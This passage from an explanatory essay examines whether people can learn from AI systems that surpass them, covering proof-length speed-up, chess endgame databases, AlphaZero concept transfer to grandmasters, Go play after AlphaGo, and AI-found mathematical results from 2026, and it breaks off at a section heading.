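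Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence, but only by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex of symbols and showing that none of them is a proof of the sentence. This proof is more than a googolplex of symbols long. The argument in the previous paragraph is much shorter because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. With that assumption as an extra axiom, the sentence has a short proof.

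Kurt Gödel published the general result, now known as the speed-up theorem, in 1936. Let *S* be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Let *T* be a stronger system, which proves everything that *S* proves and something more. Write *L*ₛ(*φ*) for the number of symbols in the shortest proof of a statement *φ* in *S*, and *L*ₜ(*φ*) for the same thing in *T*. Then for every function *f* that a program can compute, there is a statement *φ* with proofs in both systems such that

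*L*ₛ(*φ*) > *f*(*L*ₜ(*φ*)).

The gap in proof length between the two systems can be as large as you like. If *f*(*n*) = 10ⁿ, for example, there is a theorem whose shortest proof has *n* symbols in *T* but more than 10ⁿ symbols in *S*. The same is true for functions that grow far faster.

The googolplex sentence is artificial, but the logician Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One is about rooted trees, which are diagrams that branch out from a single point. In any long enough sequence of these trees, where the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12 and so on, some tree fits inside a later one. The number of symbols in the shortest Peano arithmetic proof of this is at least 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, with a thousand twos. There is a short proof in a stronger system that can also reason about sets of numbers.

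George Boolos, another logician, devised an example that shows where the saving comes from. Imagine an endless row of numbered dominoes. Domino 1 falls, and every domino that falls knocks over the next. The problem is to prove that domino *f*(5, 5) falls, where three rules define *f*:

- *f*(*x*, 1) = 2
- *f*(1, *y* + 1) = *f*(1, *y*) + 2
- *f*(*x* + 1, *y* + 1) = *f*(*x*, *f*(*x* + 1, *y*))

When the first number is 1, *f* doubles the second number. When the first number is 2, *f* gives powers of two, and when it is 3, *f* gives towers of twos. *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and *f*(5, 5) is vastly bigger. A proof that goes from each domino to the next would have more steps than the universe has atoms.

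A person would immediately say that all the dominoes fall, so this one does too. Boolos's short proof makes this precise using sets. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next. The fallen dominoes form an inductive set, so it is enough to show that *f*(5, 5) belongs to every inductive set. When the first argument is 1, *f* starts at 2 and repeatedly adds 2, so its values stay in every inductive set. When the first argument is 2, *f* repeatedly applies the previous case, so its values stay there too. Three more steps of this kind extend the result to a first argument of 5.

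In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave this problem to several programs that search for proofs automatically. None could solve it unaided. When the researchers supplied a definition of "inductive" and one other piece of shorthand, the programs worked out the necessary lemmas themselves, and in one variant a program called E needed only a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that the astronomical length applies to proofs that use no lemmas, the kind most automatic provers look for. Good concepts therefore replaced a proof too long to exist in this universe with one that a student could learn in an afternoon.

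This is encouraging for anyone faced with millions of lines of Lean, because the right definition might make the proof much shorter. But there is no practical way to find out in advance whether a much shorter proof exists. Ruling out a proof of 1,000 symbols in an alphabet of 50 might mean considering up to 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. If the shorter proof uses a stronger axiom, someone also has to decide whether to believe that the axiom is true, or at least consistent. The speed-up theorem guarantees enormous gaps in proof length only for some theorems, and it doesn't show that the four colour theorem or the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.

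No person or AI system can write down a googolplex of symbols, so machines have no advantage with proofs of that length. People could fall behind when a proof is short enough for a machine to write but too long for people to read, and neither people nor machines can find a shorter version.

### Perfect play with little to learn

In some chess endgames, the answers are perfect but there may be hardly any explanation to extract. For positions with only a few pieces left, programmers have built databases that contain the best move in every position. The program lists every possible position, marks the checkmates, and works backwards from them. It marks each position where the player to move can reach a checkmate, then each position where every move allows the opponent to do so, and so on until no more positions can be marked. The finished database contains only a result for each position, without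 any plans or principles.

One such ending is two bishops against a knight. Since the nineteenth century, chess books had treated it as generally a draw if the defender could reach a certain fortress. In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a database showing that the bishops nearly always win, although they may need as many as 66 moves. Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, wanted to know whether a person could learn to win it. John Roycroft, a leading authority on chess endgames, studied the ending at length with material from the database and then tried to win it against perfect defence. He learned something about it but never mastered it.

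Michie had an explanation for why people could learn so little from a perfect player. A database relies on an enormous memory, and a program that searches ahead relies on a huge number of calculations. People can't manage much of either, so they need concepts that replace many stored positions with a little thinking. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of methods that people can use. The bishop ending also shows that a short description may not help. The rules of chess and the instructions for working backwards fit on a few pages and determine every entry in the database, but nobody can carry out those instructions in their head.

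Roycroft was only one person, and he had no teacher who understood the ending. A better set of concepts may exist that nobody has found. The grandmaster John Nunn later used Thompson's databases to write books on several endgames, with rules and typical manoeuvres that players could learn, so people can learn from databases when there are patterns to find. Other endings may have very few patterns. One seven-piece position takes 549 moves to win against the best defence, and the chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would play similarly long six-piece endings no better than a beginner.

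Some AI discoveries in other fields may be like this. That would be a real loss for anyone who had to judge the moves in advance. But if a result contains no ideas that carry over to other problems, a student who skips it hasn't missed much.

### Accurate or comprehensible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that something similar applies to every sufficiently advanced AI system. In a 2019 paper on what he calls unexplainability, he notes that a neural network reaches a decision by combining a very large number of numerical weights. A completely accurate explanation of the decision would have to include everything that contributed to it, which amounts to the network itself, and no person can comprehend that. He concludes that any explanation people can comprehend must leave out some of what contributed, and so can't be completely accurate.

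A companion paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), offers a proof of a related claim, that people can't accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any human. If a person could, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. Even if this argument works, it concerns prediction, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that being unpredictable and being unexplainable are different. Chess students can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but they can often follow her reasons afterwards, because following an idea is generally much easier than finding it.

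The dilemma about explanations is harder to dismiss, because a complete account of a large network would be useless to a human reader. But an explanation can be incomplete without being inaccurate, and Yampolskiy treats the two as the same. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. If you squeeze it into half a litre at the same temperature, the pressure doubles, because the molecules hit each part of the walls about twice as often. This explanation leaves out the path of every molecule, yet it accounts for the change and lets you predict what happens at a third of a litre and apply the same idea to a bicycle pump.

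Yampolskiy himself cites a result of this kind by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. For some rules, the only way to find out what the cells will do seems to be to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and, for some of these rules, found a simpler rule that governed the blocks. It correctly predicted the large-scale pattern without tracking the small-scale detail.

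The comparison with physics has limits. Pressure is predictable because the differences between molecules average out, but in a computer program, one instruction out of a million can determine the outcome. A summary that omits that instruction may be correct for every ordinary case and still miss the one that matters. Simplified explanations of an AI system therefore need testing against new cases, especially rare ones, and people who rely on such an explanation for safety need to know where it fails.

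Someone who wants to learn from an AI system usually needs to understand only what the system found. She can study a proof without understanding the network that wrote it, just as students learn geometry without knowing anything about their teachers' neurons. Yampolskiy's argument applies to a finding only if the finding is itself as complex as a network, as the strategy in a long chess endgame may be.

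### A model of pace

Even if each result had an explanation that a person could learn in a few weeks, there might be too many results to learn. Nautilus describes most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts as "not understandable to a human mathematician" in their present form and notes that OpenAI has retracted some because of mistakes. Somebody has to digest the rest, which is what mathematicians call turning a correct but obscure proof into ideas that people can explain and reuse.

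A simple formula describes the race. Let *H* be the number of hours that experts spend on digestion each year, *N* the number of new results a year and *d* the average number of hours needed to digest one. The share of new results that people come to understand, which we can call coverage, is

coverage = *H* / (*N* × *d*),

up to a maximum of 100%. Nobody has measured *d* for these papers, so assume that it is 200 hours, about five weeks of full-time work. The 722 papers then need 144,400 hours. If an expert works 2,000 hours a year, that is about 72 person-years.

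Now suppose that 72 experts do nothing else, so coverage starts at 100%. Suppose also that the number of results doubles every year, while better tools and writing cut the time per result by 30% a year. The total work then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 each year.

| Years from start | New results that year | Hours to digest one | Results digested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 722 | 200 | 722 | 100% |
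| 1 | 1,444 | 140 | 1,031 | 71% |
| 2 | 2,888 | 98 | 1,473 | 51% |
| 3 | 5,776 | 69 | 2,105 | 36% |
| 4 | 11,552 | 48 | 3,007 | 26% |
| 5 | 23,104 | 34 | 4,296 | 19% |

After five years the experts digest almost six times as many results a year as they did at the start, but coverage has dropped to about 19%. If the time per result halved every year instead, that would exactly cancel the growth in results, and coverage would stay at 100%.

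More experts would also help. To keep coverage at 100% with the rates in the table, their number would have to grow by 40% a year, from 72 to about 390 after five years. That is a small fraction of the world's mathematicians, so at this scale the problem is mainly one of priorities. But the fraction wouldn't stay small, because at the same rates the work would need over 2,000 full-time experts after ten years and about 60,000 after twenty. The 722 papers also came from one company in one release. If a release of that size came every month, the starting figure would be 866 experts instead of 72.

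In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk from August, Litt (2026) told a story in which AI systems become far better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. He emphasised that it wasn't a prediction, but he saw a "massive explosion of mathematical outputs" already beginning. A month later, *A beginning for mathematics* set out his hopeful alternative, in which mathematical institutions deepen human understanding while AI transforms research. In the formula, institutions largely determine *H*. The essay in Nautilus reports that many mathematicians want doctoral programmes to put less weight on solving a problem and more on digesting the solution and explaining it to others, which would add expert hours without adding experts.

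The formula treats hours as interchangeable, although an expert in geometry may be no help with a result in number theory. It also counts every result equally, but if people chose well, the 19% they understood could include nearly all the important ideas. A single idea might also explain fifty results at once, sharply reducing the average time per result.

AI systems can also build new results on earlier ones that nobody has understood yet. If a result depends on four of these, a reader may have to work through all five, and the average time needed to understand a result will rise as the backlog grows.

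The time per result can't keep falling forever, either. If 200 hours halved every year, it would fall to about six hours after five years and 12 minutes after ten. A skilled human or AI teacher might well explain a difficult theorem in six hours, but it is hard to believe anyone could understand one in 12 minutes. Once the time per result stops falling, a fixed number of experts can understand only a fixed number of new results each year. They could keep learning indefinitely, but if the number of results kept doubling each year, the share they understood would halve each year.

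## What have people learned from AI systems that beat them at games?

Games give some of the best evidence on whether people can learn from machines that are better than them, because machines have been better at games for years and the results are easy to score. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. There are far too many possible games of Go to search them all. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

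AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, so it didn't inherit human habits. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) compared its first moves in chess with those in five centuries of human games. AlphaZero began training with almost no preference among White's 20 possible first moves, and gradually narrowed its choices to the equivalent of about seven equally common ones. Early human players almost always moved the king's pawn first, and by the end of the twentieth century the best players still used the equivalent of fewer than four moves. People had started with a habit and slowly relaxed it, so they could easily have missed good ideas that didn't fit it.

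### How to find an idea inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, without knowing in advance what they would be. They then tried to teach the ideas to grandmasters.

For each position, AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then explores how the game might continue and chooses a line of play. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, with 16,384 of them at one of the stages that Schut and colleagues studied. They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in that position.

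To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it considered and rejected. Write *z*⁺ₜ for the network's list of numbers *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ for the list at the same point in the rejected line. They looked for weights such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*,

while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. This makes most of the weights zero, which is why such a list is called a sparse vector. (If all the weights were zero the condition would hold trivially, so that answer has to be excluded.) For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

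Suppose the network used only three numbers, and a position was (4, 7, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 7, 3) in the rejected one. Weights of (1, 0, 0) give scores of 4 and 1, which satisfy the condition. Weights of (0, 0, −1) give −1 and −3, which also satisfy it, so one comparison isn't enough to tell which number mattered. Schut and colleagues therefore used many comparisons for each concept, with rejected lines that branched off at different points. They also focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because an idea that only the stronger version had learned was likely to be advanced.

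Many of the resulting candidates were ideas that people already knew or that applied to only one position. A useful idea should help someone else play better, so Schut and colleagues tried to teach each candidate to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It quickly reached a level that would otherwise have taken at least 10,000 more rounds of self-play. A copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

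Next they checked whether AlphaZero's games expressed the idea better than human games did. They ran 17,184 positions from each through the network and extracted a set of basic patterns from each collection. Then they tried to rebuild the candidate's weights by mixing *k* patterns from one set or the other, much as you might try to match a colour using two different boxes of paint. If the human patterns are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and AlphaZero's are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the novelty score is

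min ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢaᵢ*‖².

Each half of the formula measures the error left after the best possible mix of patterns, where *β* and *γ* are the amounts of each pattern. A positive score means AlphaZero's patterns left less error. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's patterns did better for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 20 in 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

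The novelty score compares what people and AlphaZero have played, using AlphaZero's network to represent the positions. An idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use could still pass as new, so the only way to find out whether grandmasters already knew an idea was to ask some of them.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. In the first phase, each tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred line. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. Each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting the repeated ones twice.

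All four players improved. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports how many puzzles each player solved.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
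| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

Between them, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. (The last gain in the table should be 9 points if the fourth player's final total was 15. The 2023 version gives a final score of 44%, which fits 7 out of 16.)

In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that brings the bishop into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5, two squares further along the diagonal. Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as if White had played the bishop to e3 at once, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

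Black's pawn move to h6 can leave the king vulnerable, though it looks like a free move. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six, but White stands better here because of the weakened king. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 would also give White's own pawns something to attack. Players have long known how to provoke a pawn in this way, but combining it with a queen sacrifice whose benefits emerge slowly seemed new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first phase and two of four in the third. The solution to one of those was to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn before attacking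 on the other side of the board.

The grandmaster could explain why a move worked and find related moves in new positions, which is somewhat more than remembering an answer. But it is hard to say exactly what the grandmaster learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles have in common, or why AlphaZero's network treats them as examples of one idea. People may be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can describe it.

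Grandmasters may also fail to learn a concept from an AI system. One concept was to gain space on the board instead of hurrying to win back a lost pawn. In the first phase, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but not all of the plan behind it. In the third phase, the same player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could hold on to the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's line, White lets Black keep the pawn and keeps advancing a pawn at the edge of the board, which weakens Black's position. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player hadn't learned the concept and might have needed more examples.

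Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts the players studied, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles and moved in both directions, so the standard error must be at least about 0.3. An improvement is still likely, though a few more or fewer solved puzzles would change the result a lot. Only a small fraction of the original candidate concepts reached the grandmasters, so the eight successes don't mean that people can learn eight thirteenths of what AlphaZero knows.

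A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared the concept lessons with lessons on random positions when they taught networks, but not when they taught people. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely with players who already look for strange moves all the time. The later puzzles may also have been easier, although random assignment makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely.

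Finally, the study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a good sign, but a player could find its move for a bad reason or choose a different move that is nearly as good. In the third phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but picked another, which counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

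### Passing a discovery on

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with a proper control group, to test whether people could preserve a machine's discovery after the machine was removed (*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*).

In one experiment, 1,155 participants played a simple game on a network of points joined by links. Each move along a link changed the player's score by between −50 and +400 points, and the player had ten moves. Most people take the largest reward available at each step. In one example, this earns 1,600 points, while accepting some losses at the start to reach the links worth 400 earns 2,650. People rarely try the second strategy because they dislike losses.

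Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, the first generation had five people and three machine players, and every later generation was entirely human. The machine players learned by trial and error, practising on 1,000 networks in the time that people practised on six.

From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched their chosen player's moves, copied them, and then tried the network themselves. Every network was different, so memorising a route did not help.

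None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy. In the human-only populations, only one person out of 600 ever found it, and four others learned it from that player. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. All 15 of these populations learned the strategy, but only nine kept it in every later generation. The people who learned directly from the machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in the human-only populations. Among the last players, three generations later, the lead was still about 229 points. Some of the benefit may have been lost over time, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

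Copying can't explain all of this, because people had to use the strategy on networks they had never seen. When Brinkmann and colleagues asked players to describe their approach, 30% to 50% in each later generation of the mixed populations wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the human-only populations. Players never saw each other's descriptions, so each had to work out the principle from the moves. But more than half didn't state it, and some of these may have imitated the pattern without knowing why it worked.

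Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems if it meets three conditions:

- It is hard for people to discover, or they would have found it without the machine.
- It is easy enough to transmit from one person to another.
- It is visibly better, so that learners know whom to copy.

Their early trials show how narrow this range can be. When the best strategy was simple, people found it themselves, and when it required a long and precise sequence of moves, they couldn't learn it or pass it on. The researchers had to adjust the game until the best strategy fell between these extremes. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn and pass on a machine's discovery, but not how many real discoveries they could learn this way. In a computer simulation of the same process, the machine's discovery no longer gave mixed populations an advantage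 when learners chose whom to copy at random.

Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example of a system whose knowledge people haven't been able to learn so far. AlphaFold is a DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold into three-dimensional shapes. It does this far better than people can, but scientists who use its predictions haven't gained a new intuition for how a protein will fold. Its knowledge meets two of the three conditions, since it is hard to discover and visibly better, but nobody knows how to transmit it. AlphaFold may resemble the endgame databases that gave chess players perfect answers without any principles. Or it may contain principles that no one has extracted yet, as AlphaZero's network did before anyone searched it.

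### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go comes closest to a natural experiment, because records of professional games go back to long before AlphaGo. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it uses a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victory.

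Shin and colleagues found that memorising the machine's openings, which works only until the opponent does something unexpected, couldn't fully explain the professionals' improvement. Players also began to use more moves that nobody had tried before. Scientific American reported that, after AlphaGo, these new moves added more to the quality of play on average than familiar ones did.

There was no comparison group of professionals who hadn't heard of AlphaGo, so other changes in the Go world could have contributed. An AI also judged the moves, which favours anyone who learned to play like an AI. This is less of a concern in Go than in most fields, because the moves the AI rates highly win games. Still, the timing is hard to explain without AI, given how little had changed in the previous 66 years.

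*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that seeing the reasoning behind an AI's moves improves human play, while watching the moves alone may not improve it much. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, astonished the commentators, but a record of the game shows only where AlphaGo placed the stone. Go programs that became widely available after 2016 let players try a different move and see how the program would respond.

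*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a smaller effect on how games begin. Beheim studied 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and measured how much the mix of opening moves changed from year to year. The rate of change jumped sharply in 2018 but returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. No new family of openings had appeared, even when he compared the first 50 moves of each game. Young professionals in the 1930s had changed the opening far more than players did after AlphaGo.

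These findings are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues. Most of Beheim's measurements concern the first two moves, and players can improve their play a great deal in the 200 that follow. The programs may also have rated many existing openings highly, leaving players little to change. But his results make it hard to claim that AI overturned everything people knew about Go.

Fashions in play can also change for reasons that have little to do with understanding. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move with a respectable record, and it vanished from professional games soon afterwards. Some of the changes since 2016 may similarly reflect deference to programs.

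The newest evidence concerns the middle of the game, where memorised openings help less. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many groups of stones are unsettled and depend on each other, so that one move can affect several of them. To calculate it, the researchers used the program KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each part of the board. They added a stone at a random point, recorded which predictions changed together, and built a table of these links. They measured tension as the table's largest eigenvalue, which is large when many strong links connect with each other.

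Since 2016, professional Go players have sustained more tension in their games than earlier professionals did, close to the level of a strong Go program. Getting better at Go doesn't by itself explain this, because stronger amateurs have less tension in their games than weaker ones. Beginners create tension by fighting over every stone, and they learn to avoid it. Modern professionals appear to have learned to leave more positions unresolved at once. They did not copy the programs' most obvious habits, such as playing each move further from the last one.

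The study's title is too strong, though. The rise began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but were still much weaker than professionals, so AI can't easily explain how the trend began. It can more plausibly explain the peak between 2016 and 2019. Professionals also don't handle the extra complexity as well as machines do. In balanced games, their error rate climbs steadily through the later middle game, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

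### The gap that remains

Even after these improvements, the best people have no realistic chance against the best programs. Go and chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the difference is *D* points, the weaker player should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Beheim notes that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, reached 5,185. A difference of 1,285 points means about one win in 1,600 games.

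In chess, Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014, and the strongest programs are rated above 3,600. Taken literally, that gap means Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in 100 games against them, or about three draws. The comparison is rough because the programs' ratings come mostly from games against each other.

So people have learned from these machines without catching up with them. But the difference in playing strength doesn't measure how much people fail to understand. Part of a program's strength comes from calculating huge numbers of continuations, and Schut and colleagues point out that nobody can transfer this ability to a person. A grandmaster might understand every important idea in a program's games and still lose, because the program makes fewer mistakes in applying them. It is also possible that people haven't discovered most of the program's ideas.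 Nobody has counted the ideas in AlphaZero or KataGo, so nobody can tell what share of them people understand, or whether that share is growing.

### What may not carry over

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and a position on the board is the same for a person and a program. Schut and colleagues could therefore teach new ideas using only positions and moves, without having to put them into words. Doctors have no equivalent of the board when they learn from a diagnostic system, which may group patients by combinations of measurements that no doctor would think to look at together. Someone has to find a way to describe these combinations before doctors can learn them.

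Feedback in games is also quick. A chess player can find out in seconds whether a program considers a move a mistake, and a game shows within hours who played better. Games therefore easily meet the third condition that Brinkmann and colleagues describe, because everyone can see which player to copy. In medicine or economic policy, it may take years to find out which of two strategies is better, and by then people may have given up on the right one.

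A game-playing program can also produce as many examples as a learner has time for. If four puzzles don't teach a concept, the learner can study 400 more. An AI system that answers a single scientific question may leave people with only one example, which makes it much harder to separate the general idea from the details of the case.

In one respect, however, learning from AI may be easier in some other fields than in games. A Go program can win without giving reasons, so people have had to work hard to extract them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that newer models can explain their actions in English, though an explanation helps only if it is correct. In mathematics, the reasons are part of the answer. A proof may be long and badly written, but it must contain every step needed to establish the result, so a person can study all of them.

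## What happened when AI systems proved theorems that people had not?

Mathematics should be one of the easier fields in which to learn from AI if a proof already contains the reasons its result is true. During 2026, AI systems settled many problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Mathematicians could explain the main idea behind some of the results within days, but for others nobody can yet explain the whole argument.

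### Primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes are one example, and the numbers from 51 to 100 are another. A primitive set can be infinite, so Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi measured its size by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in the set, using natural logarithms. In 1966 they conjectured that if all the numbers in the set are large, this total can't be much more than 1. Before 2026, the best proven limit was about 1.4.

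OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof autonomously. Jared Lichtman, the Stanford mathematician who had proved the earlier limit, called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant, according to a repost by the forum user Warl0k3. By May, Lichtman and seven others, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, had published a rewritten proof.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) extracts from the AI's work an idea that can be explained in a paragraph. You start with a number *n* and divide it by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime. The probability of choosing any particular power of the prime *p* is log *p* / log *n*. From 12, you can divide by 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of about 28%, 44% and 28%. If you repeat this, you eventually reach 1. With suitably adjusted probabilities, the process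 can also run in reverse, starting at 1 and climbing forever. Every number it reaches divides all the later ones, so it can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1. For a large number *n*, that chance is very close to 1/(*n* log *n*), and the conjecture follows.

Mathematicians understand this result well enough to explain why it holds and have used the idea elsewhere. The same method proved a second conjecture from 1966, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. It also gave a shorter proof of a theorem that had taken Lichtman much more work a few years earlier. Alexeev and colleagues suggest that people missed the proof because earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, and the corresponding statement for that process is false.

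It is hard to separate the discovery of these proofs from the work of understanding them. GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proofs of both 1966 conjectures by itself, but for the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people supplied the random process and suggested two of the intermediate results. ChatGPT proposed additional remarks, and Alexeev and colleagues kept five and discarded several. People wrote and checked the final proofs. Many of the ideas first appeared in public discussions on a website about Erdős's problems, so mathematicians outside the team could contribute.

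### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs, and grids can have somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that for any exponent even slightly above 1, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough. On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample.

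Within a week, nine mathematicians had published a shorter, simpler and slightly more general version of the proof, which people had checked. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the points come from number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. The construction gives fewer unit distances when a quantity called the root discriminant is larger. The root discriminant usually grows as the systems get bigger, which would ruin the construction, but in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build an infinite tower of systems in which it stays below a fixed limit. Number theorists already knew about these towers, which probably made the AI's argument much easier to understand.

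Other people soon built on it. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, found sets with at least a constant times *n*^1.014114 unit distances. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion of the best exponent that began on May 21 and an optimised construction from June 6. Senger had worked on the upper limit for the number of unit distances until he got stuck in 2021, and he published his unfinished attempt because the AI result had revived interest in the problem. The best known upper limit still has an exponent of 4/3, so much of the problem remains open.

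### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial functions that take several numbers as input and return the same number of outputs. The conjecture was that if you can work out the input from the output near every point, you can do so everywhere. In July, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample, a function of three variables that is reversible near every point but sends three different inputs to the same output. The announcement came on a Sunday, and mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

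The function takes up three lines, and anyone who knows school algebra can check that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). But this check doesn't show why such a function exists. More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once, and there are far fewer coefficients to adjust. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

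Two days after the announcement, Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He first considered multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) can come from three such multiplications, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. So you can't recover the two polynomials from the product alone, but you can if you also know that the linear factor was near *x* − 1. A slight change to the product moves its three roots only slightly, so you can still tell which one belongs to the linear factor. The multiplication is therefore reversible near any particular input, as long as the two polynomials have no root in common.

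Tao then had to restrict the inputs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He found a restriction that works and checked it by calculation, but admitted that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. So people now understand why the function is reversible in small regions but not overall, though they don't fully understand why the last step works. Tao built on earlier geometric explanations, and used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations.

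### Papers nobody could read
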